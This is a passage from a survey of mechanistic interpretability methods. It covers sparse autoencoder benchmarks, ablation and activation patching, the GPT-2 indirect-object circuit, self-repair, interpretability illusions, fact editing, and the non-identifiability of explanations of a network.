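Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new design report the same baselines, with several seeds, and look at the gap on each score separately. Some evidence also suggests that SAE features can reflect what a network has learned. Heap and colleagues cite a chess study in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

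### Comparisons on practical tasks

Researchers can test whether SAEs help with a task people already care about, which avoids the question of true features. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets for probing, with targets such as whether a headline made the front page. They expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions, where a probe with access to every activation can easily learn the wrong thing. So they tried small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data.

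They picked the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, first from a set of ordinary methods and then from the same set with SAE probes added. Adding SAE probes did not improve the average result when training sets were small or unbalanced, and slightly lowered it under normal conditions. Validation scores would mislead when labels were wrong or test data had changed, so in those cases they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage.

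Kantamneni and colleagues also showed how an unequal comparison can make SAE probes look more successful. When both SAE probes and ordinary methods used only a text's last token, the SAE probes did better on 2.2 per cent of datasets. This rose to 19.6 per cent when only the SAE probes could use every token, then fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary methods could too. SAE features also led the researchers to wrongly labelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, but they later found that logistic regression could identify these as well. In their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they add that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness.

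*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model, which means changing its activations so that it writes about the concept. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for mentioning the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

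| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means takes the average activation vector of texts with the concept and subtracts the average of texts without it. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of additional weights.

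Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the automatic names of SAE features. If a name was wrong, the SAE was tested on a concept its feature did not represent, while the other methods learned the concept from examples. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the feature, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of its deficit in detection therefore came from the names, not from a lack of suitable features. The success is modest because counting words worked almost as well, and choosing features this way did not improve steering.

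In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that better labels can improve steering too. They matched SAE features with the topic tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, SAE steering with these labels came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though it still scored below prompting.

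The LoRA score is not quite comparable because it is for the original AxBench concepts. Prompting also did better on the new labels, which suggests that they were easier. But easier labels alone would not explain why the gap between SAEs and prompting nearly closed on the rating for mentioning the concept. The features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their old automatic names, so choosing good features seems to matter as well as naming them correctly.

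The DeepMind report tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests, including some disguised with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the SAE was probably discarding relevant information.

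Smith and colleagues cited this result and several others when they announced that they would give SAE research a lower priority. They had still found SAEs helpful for spotting faults in datasets. They also acknowledged that SAEs had beaten proper baselines in a few cases, such as stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code, but thought most of these cases were niche or contrived.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that probing was the wrong test. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable parts, a probe on a few of those parts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers do better with a few sensible concepts, rather than testing SAEs themselves. One of the report's authors replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap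 implied the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

Marks sees more promise for SAEs in tasks that lack suitable labelled data. He and his colleagues had used SAE features to remove gender information from an occupation classifier without examples that separated gender from occupation. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought. By the end of the exchange, he and one of the DeepMind researchers agreed that SAEs resemble clustering methods, which help people make partial sense of data without revealing the directions a model uses. The DeepMind researcher thought SAEs could still help generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but was unsure whether they do this better than methods that need fewer resources.

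## Interventions: ablation, patching and circuits

Probe scores and feature names are based on associations, so they don't show whether the network uses what they describe. To test whether a component matters, researchers change it and rerun the network.

Neural networks are unusually well suited to intervention experiments. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) points out that researchers know every connection in a network exactly, can read all its values at once and can repeat an intervention as often as they like. Most causal research has none of these advantages. But an intervention may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so the result may describe the altered network better than the original.

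### Removing and replacing activations

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Something has to take its place, and researchers commonly choose between three options:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a collection of prompts.
- Resample ablation sets it to the output the component had on another prompt, picked at random.

Suppose a component outputs 10 if a sentence repeats a name and 8 if it doesn't, and the next layer subtracts 9. The result is normally 1 or −1. Zero ablation makes it −9, far outside the usual range, so any damage may come from the strange value and not from the missing information about names. Mean ablation makes it 0 if the two kinds of sentence are equally common. Resampling gives 1 or −1, both of which are normal, but the outcome varies from draw to draw, so researchers have to average over many draws.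 (Causal scrubbing, a method for testing a whole hypothesis about a network, builds on resampling.)

Activation patching replaces a component's activations with those from a chosen prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activations.
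2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but give one component its stored activations from the clean run.

If the model answers "Paris" in the third run, the component probably carries information that matters for the answer. Researchers often measure the effect with logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. The logit difference, LD, is here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

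effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run, and 0 when a component's clean activations are patched into the corrupted run. The patch has then restored half of the difference between the two runs. Ablation tests whether the model's normal answer depends on a component, while patching in this direction tests whether the component's clean activations are enough to restore that answer.

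### The indirect-object circuit

Researchers combine these experiments to find circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour. The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model was given unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. It gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 per cent of cases. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

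Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces a head's output only along selected routes, such as the route to the final logits that bypasses all other attention heads. Three heads in the late layers, which they called name mover heads, had a strong positive effect along this route. These heads take most of their information from the position of the correct name and seem to copy whatever name is there. When Wang and colleagues fed other names through them, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

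They then looked for heads that affect where the name movers get their information, and found four that steer them away from the repeated name. In earlier layers, they found heads that detect the repetition. On their account, the model finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. If each head is counted separately at each position in the sentence, the circuit makes up 1.1 per cent of the model's attention heads.

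Wang and colleagues scored the circuit by running the model with all the other heads mean-ablated. They took the averages over sentences with the same structure as those in the task but with three different names. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name had been repeated.

The logit difference fell by 0.46, from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit reproduced 87 per cent of the model's performance, which is its faithfulness score. This score depended on the MLP layers as well as the 26 heads, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs in place. When they removed every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

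A high faithfulness score also does not mean that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues built a simpler version of their circuit that left out several heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, a faithfulness score of about 97 per cent, which was higher than the more complete circuit's score.

They therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should get worse by the same amount. When they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time, the full circuit's performance stayed close to the model's, but the simpler circuit's did not. When they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, they found some for which the full circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Both circuits therefore failed the hardest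 version of the test. The full circuit passed a third test, minimality, because every head in it changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value in some combination.

The best evidence for the explanation is a prediction it made possible. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Inserting a sentence about John instead left the error rate at 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

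### Redundancy and self-repair

Ablation can miss components that matter. Suppose a network gives the right answer if either of two components is active, and both normally are. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither is involved. Testing pairs would reveal them, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and this test would still miss three components that are each sufficient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, a philosophical term for an effect with several causes, each sufficient to produce it.

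When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Eight other heads made up for the loss, including several that had not previously been copying the correct name. Wang and colleagues called these heads backup name movers and suspected that dropout was responsible, since training with randomly disabled units might favour networks with spare components.

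McGrath and colleagues found the same phenomenon in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. They used 1,209 prompts about facts and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the answer's logit through the residual stream, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

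Ablation can understate a layer's direct contribution because later layers compensate. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. This compensation was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. A middle layer that directly contributed 2 logits would therefore appear to contribute only about 0.6 in an ablation experiment.

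In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) later studied single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

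Part of this repair needs no backup component. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the vector, which reduces S to a smaller value S′ and makes all the remaining contributions larger. For a head with nothing after it except this step, the change in the logit is

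(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair. Zero ablation can change the scale especially strongly. Zero-ablating one head in the last layer of a small model sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct effect on that logit was positive.

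A related kind of compensation occurs without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, whereas contributions from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed the same way. Checkpoints from early in training did not show the pattern, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

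Patrawala and colleagues also intervened on single layers and found that the cancellation grew with the size of the previous layer's contribution. Ablating a layer in such a model therefore removes both its contribution and the correction that would have followed. The cancellation cannot explain the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit, because GPT-2 was one of the two model families that did not show it. But it does make features harder to interpret, since a feature researchers find after one layer may be partly gone after the next.

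Compensation is usually incomplete, so removing an important component still tends to have some effect, and comparing direct and total effects can show where compensation occurs. But a small effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. An ablation score mixes the contributions of the component that produces an answer in the intact network and the one that would take over if it were removed, and McGrath and colleagues raise the question of which is responsible for the answer.

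### Patching a direction the network never used

Redundancy hides real causes, but patching can also make a component look like a cause when it normally has no influence. The problem arises when researchers patch a single direction in activation space instead of a whole component. Let a be the activations from one prompt, b those from another, and d a direction of length 1. Patching from a into b along d gives

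b + ((a − b) · d) d

which replaces the part of b that lies along d and leaves the rest alone.

Consider a hidden state with two numbers, (u, v). The first, u, is 1 if a concept is present and −1 if it is absent, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read v, which determines the output, but v is 0 for every input. Now take a = (1, 0), b = (−1, 0) and the direction d = (1, 1)/√2:

(a − b) · d = 2/√2 = √2

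patched state = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The patch changes the output from 0 to 1 by moving the difference between the prompts from u into v, which activates a path that no real input uses. The change makes it look as if d represents the concept and the network uses it. Replacing the entire hidden state would have given (1, 0) and left the output at 0.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion and looked for it in GPT-2 small. They used the indirect-object task, where the model needs to know whether the repeated name came first or second. They looked for a direction that carries this information using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have the desired effect on the output. They searched an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had not found to be important, and the residual stream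 just after it.

The MLP layer is a likely place for an illusion because it computes 3,072 hidden activations but passes on only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues split each direction into a part that later calculations can read and a part that they cannot, then patched again without the unread part. (For the residual stream, they counted as unread whatever the name movers do not read.)

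| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of 100 per cent makes the two names equally likely, and a larger fall makes the model prefer the wrong name. Removing the unread part of the direction in the MLP layer eliminated most of its effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones and found an even more effective direction there, so training can find a direction that works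 even in a layer that has learned nothing.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as facts about how the network represents information, and they argue that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. Their example is a small network from the original paper. For an input x, its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Both sides agree that the third number carries the signal. Patching it from input 5 into input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, but Wu and colleagues calculate that the output reaches only 1.8 if the patch leaves out the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output.

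This calculation leaves a direction shorter than 1, but the patching formula requires a length of exactly 1. Rescaling the direction to that length gives an output of 5, so the good direction passes the test, but the illusory one passes too. A network's single output depends on only one direction in the hidden state, so removing the part that doesn't affect the output turns both into the same direction. The small network therefore cannot show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the distinction between the two directions is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden state swaps them.

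Wu and colleagues' objection to the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. Patching the direction in the MLP layer flipped only 4.2 per cent of the predictions. They would count that as a failure to find anything, since they reach about 85 per cent in other work. The patch also cut the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, but this still leaves the right name about six times as likely as the wrong one. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a fall is large for one of several components sharing a task, because three like it would be enough to flip the answer.

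The two sides largely agree on the facts about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they flipped about 70 per cent of predictions by intervening on the residual stream and 4 per cent by intervening on the MLP layer. They too concluded that the MLP layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names. The two sides still disagree about whether a careful researcher would have been misled. Either way, patching the whole component is a useful precaution, because it moves only activations that the component actually produced and does not depend on how one divides up a direction.

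### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers often support a claim about where a network stores something by editing that location and showing that the network's behaviour changes. Meng and colleagues did this with factual knowledge in 2022. They located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the word vectors of its subject. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", one model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 with the noise. Restoring the original activations in a few layers brings back some of this probability, and the layers that restore the most are supposed to hold the fact. On average, these were MLP layers in the early and middle part of the model. Meng and colleagues then designed ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one such layer.

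ROME works well, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that its success does not depend on where the fact appears to be stored. For 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the paper compared the tracing result with how well ROME could replace the fact with a falsehood. At layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits in this model, the correlation was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero.

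They also measured how much of the variation in editing success each factor could explain. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. ROME's average success rate was above 96 per cent in every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result was similar for other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to make the model produce the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing.

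Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing and editing are ways of answering different questions, and that an edit in one layer can override information that has built up in others. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong about where the information is. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific mechanism. They showed that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction in an MLP layer, and that this intervention almost entirely stops working without the unread part of the direction. An edit can therefore succeed by creating a new path through a layer that never held the fact. Under either explanation, a successful edit shows that researchers can control the behaviour from that layer, which is useful, but it does not confirm that the behaviour originates there.

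### Sensitivity to the method

In causal tracing, the method used to corrupt the prompt also affects where a fact appears to be located. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL and corrupted the prompts in two ways, by adding noise to the subject and by swapping it for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The measured effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swapped subjects. Across several versions of the experiment, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

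The choice of corruption also changed which heads appeared to belong to the indirect-object circuit. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by the probability of the correct name, swapping names found one of the three name movers and neither of the two heads that detect duplicates. Adding noise found none of the name movers and one of the duplicate heads. All the detected heads were in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, but neither method came close to recovering all of it. Finding that circuit had required path patching and a good deal of manual inspection.

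Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike any it has processed before. In one case, noise made a duplicate-detecting head appear to harm performance, although earlier evidence showed that it helps. The noise had largely erased the head's normal attention pattern. They recommend swapping tokens instead, which produces natural prompts, and measuring the logit difference rather than probability, which can miss components that work against the correct answer. They do not claim that noise generally inflates results, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peaks.

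Even a natural swap limits what a patching experiment can find. Exchanging the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum leaves unchanged everything the two prompts share, including that both are about a landmark's location. A component that recognises questions about location would have the same activations in both runs, so patching it would have no effect, however much the answer depended on it. Similarly, when a faithfulness score is measured with mean ablation, any information the reference sentences share with the task stays in the ablated model, and the score includes performance that the circuit could not achieve without it. A score of 87 per cent therefore depends on how the rest of the model was ablated as well as on the circuit.

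*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study in which minor experimental choices changed the circuits researchers found, and other work in which circuits failed to generalise to new inputs. Exhaustive searches of very small networks have also revealed several incompatible circuits for the same behaviour.

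## When several explanations fit the same network

More than one explanation of a network can pass the same tests. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if different values of it always lead to different distributions of data. Suppose a researcher can observe only the sum of two numbers:

a = 2, b = 3, so a + b = 5

a = 1, b = 4, so a + b = 5

Measuring only the sum a + b, however many times, cannot identify a and b individually. The researcher would also have to measure something else, such as a − b, or assume something, such as a = b. Some ambiguity is harmless. If a + b = 5 and ab = 6, the numbers must be 2 and 3, but either could be a, so the pair is identifiable up to order.

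Circuits can also vary for reasons unrelated to identifiability. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that a circuit depends on the sampled inputs and the selection procedure as well as on the model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that a new batch of similar prompts can change the circuit, but that a better search method greatly reduces this effect. Rephrasing the prompts also changed the circuit, because prompts built on different templates tend to activate different circuits. Non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect search.

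### A formal definition

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues define an interpretability task by three choices:

- μ, a distribution of questions about the network, such as "What would the output be if this activation were zero?"
- E, the class of admissible explanations, such as all linear probes or all circuits below a certain size
- D, a measure of the error between an explanation's answer and the network's

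Let C be the network together with the inputs of interest, q(C) the true answer to question q, and Sₑ(q) the answer that follows from explanation e. The expected error of e is

L(e) = average of D(q(C), Sₑ(q)) over questions q drawn from μ

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest expected error, ignoring differences that researchers declared irrelevant in advance.

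A redundant network shows how each choice matters. Suppose components A and B both copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either is active. The table gives the outputs for an input of 1.

| Question | Network | "It reads A" | "It reads B" | "It reads either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

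If μ contains only the first question, all three explanations have an expected error of 0, so the task is not identifiable. If the four questions are equally likely, the expected errors are ¼, ¼ and 0, so the third explanation is best. But if E contains only explanations that name a single component, the first two are equally good, with an error of ¼ each, and repeating the ablations will never distinguish them.

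Identifiability therefore depends on the task as well as the network. The effect of ablating A is identifiable because the experiment specifies it completely, but the claim that A is where the network performs the computation is not. Méloux and colleagues think that most common interpretability tasks are non-identifiable, though they call their framework tentative. They also note that a wider range of questions separates more explanations but takes more experiments to answer, and that a larger class of explanations can fit the network better but leaves more explanations tied.

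### Counting rival explanations

The same group had already counted the explanations that fit equally well in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They then tried to explain the network using two common strategies.

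With the first strategy, researchers find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs of 0 or 1 outputs 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if 1 and 2 both count as "on", but AND if only 2 does. These choices multiply across neurons, and the 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

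With the second strategy, researchers start from an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate variables. They test a match by patching in the neurons' activations from another input, making the same change in the algorithm, and checking whether the two outputs agree. The share of tests in which they agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried only two of the 56 XOR algorithms they could construct. They found 159 ways to match the variables to neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for both algorithms.

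They repeated the counts for many networks trained on simple logic gates.

| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of the XOR network | 45,543 | 159 |
| Median with hidden layers of 2 units | 38 | 8 |
| Median with hidden layers of 5 units | 910,000 | 3,700 |
| Networks with exactly one explanation | none | under 2% |

The medians leave out networks for which the search found no explanation. The circuit-first counts are too low because the search skipped the denser circuits.

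The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only by a connection that has no effect. XOR also has only four input combinations, so few tests could rule out a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, though the decline levelled off after four gates. The problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

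*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looks for competing explanations in three families of pre-trained language models by testing every subset of selected groups of neurons. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Zero ablation and resampling also gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so the choice of intervention can determine which explanation the evidence supports.

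### Matching a network to almost any algorithm

The algorithm-first strategy relies on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Roughly, each intervention on the algorithm must correspond to an intervention on the system that has a matching effect. Whether an algorithm meets this standard depends heavily on how researchers translate the system's states into the algorithm's variables.

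*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of a system with four binary inputs. One variable, d₁, is 1 if the first two inputs are equal. Another, d₂, is 1 if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and the system outputs d₂. No variable records whether the last two inputs are equal. But we can define a new variable, b₂, that is 1 if d₁ = d₂ and 0 otherwise. Then b₂ is 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal, and the output is 1 exactly when d₁ = b₂. Described with d₁ and b₂, the system checks each pair separately and then compares the results. The translation loses no information, so both descriptions are correct about the system's behaviour, including under suitably translated interventions.

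Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible translation of a layer's activations, which they call an alignment map. They proved that a perfect map then exists between a network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
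3. In every layer, some vector of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, the activations determine the input, as in the argument that BERT's activations contain as much information as the sentence. A flexible enough map can therefore compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from the activations. When researchers swap in a value from another input, the map must turn the result back into activations that produce the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The theorem covers interventions that use values from actual inputs, the kind researchers normally test.

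A map that exists may still be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used the indirect-object task, Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and a simple algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order of the two names. A non-linear map reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task.

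In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps, which distributed alignment search normally uses, roughly tracked the model's performance and came close to perfect only when it was fully trained. On a separate task, comparing pairs of vectors, linear maps did much worse in a small network's third layer than in earlier ones. Non-linear maps did well in every layer, but a researcher who tried only linear maps might have concluded that the third layer no longer held the relevant variables.

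Despite its perfect scores, the learned map failed on test sentences with names absent from the training sentences. It had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read the model. One algorithm for the vector task also scored only about 50 per cent with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they trained. Researchers therefore cannot always find a match in practice, but a high score from a flexible map is weak evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

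### Sparse autoencoders that find different features

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would reveal one definitive list of a model's features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 (about 43 per cent) had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in an SAE half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding these unmatched features to the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10 per cent, so they contained information that the smaller SAE had missed.

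Larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also combine features, because the sparsity penalty favours one active feature over two. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, a large SAE may learn nine features such as "blue square" instead of the six. This is stronger evidence against a definitive list of features than the gaps in a small dictionary, because a small dictionary can be incomplete without being wrong.

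Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a large one. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and several other things. It explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns are incomplete. Given the parts, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

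Different random seeds can also change the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order. They matched the features across each pair to maximize average similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its input weights and its direction both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same partner. In Pythia 160M, 42 per cent of 32,768 features were shared, and in Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent of about 131,000. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

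Some of the unshared features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. But features that recurred in more SAEs had better naming scores on average. Barez and colleagues likewise report that frequent, clear features tend to be more stable than rare ones.

Leask and colleagues found much more agreement between SAEs of the same size, with close matches for 94 per cent of features. Their SAEs used an ordinary sparsity penalty, and most were smaller. Paulo and Belrose found that both differences increase overlap, as does longer training, while the TopK design reduces it. The instability therefore comes partly from the SAE's design and training.

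Whether different seeds show non-identifiability in the strict sense is also debatable, because the formal definition concerns ties between the best explanations. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE's loss, which are solutions that no small change improves. Two local optima can have different losses, and neither has to be the best solution, so the disagreement could mean that training failed to find the best one. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more practical definition, under which an SAE is identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same dictionary and feature activations, apart from order and sign. Under that definition, identifiability also depends on the training procedure, so researchers have to fix that too.

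Two dictionaries can also differ feature by feature but cover the same ground. Consider these three directions, each of length 1:

(1, 2, 2)/3, (2, 1, −2)/3, (2, −2, 1)/3

The three directions span the same three-dimensional space as the coordinate axes, but none has a cosine similarity above 0.67 to any axis. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore count all three as unshared. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) investigates this possibility in real SAEs and calls the result "subspace recovery without feature identifiability". The runs recover the same region of activation space more consistently than they recover the same features within it.

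### From many explanations to scepticism

These results invite a sceptical argument:

1. Several explanations of the same behaviour pass the field's tests.
2. The explanations contradict each other, so at most one is true.
3. No further evidence could decide between them.
4. Therefore, researchers cannot know how the network produces the behaviour.

The first premise is well supported for small networks, and for larger ones in some of the settings researchers have tried. But this support always depends on the test. In the exhaustive search for circuits, a candidate circuit only had to produce the right outputs when run by itself, which does not show that the full network uses it.

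The second premise is often false. Two circuits can each be sufficient for a behaviour, as A and B are in the redundant network, and they conflict only if somebody claims that one is the sole cause. A neuron that adds its inputs separates them both as OR does and as AND does. The two descriptions in Geiger and colleagues' example are also both true. Explanations really conflict when they lead to different predictions about the same intervention, such as whether the output survives ablating A.

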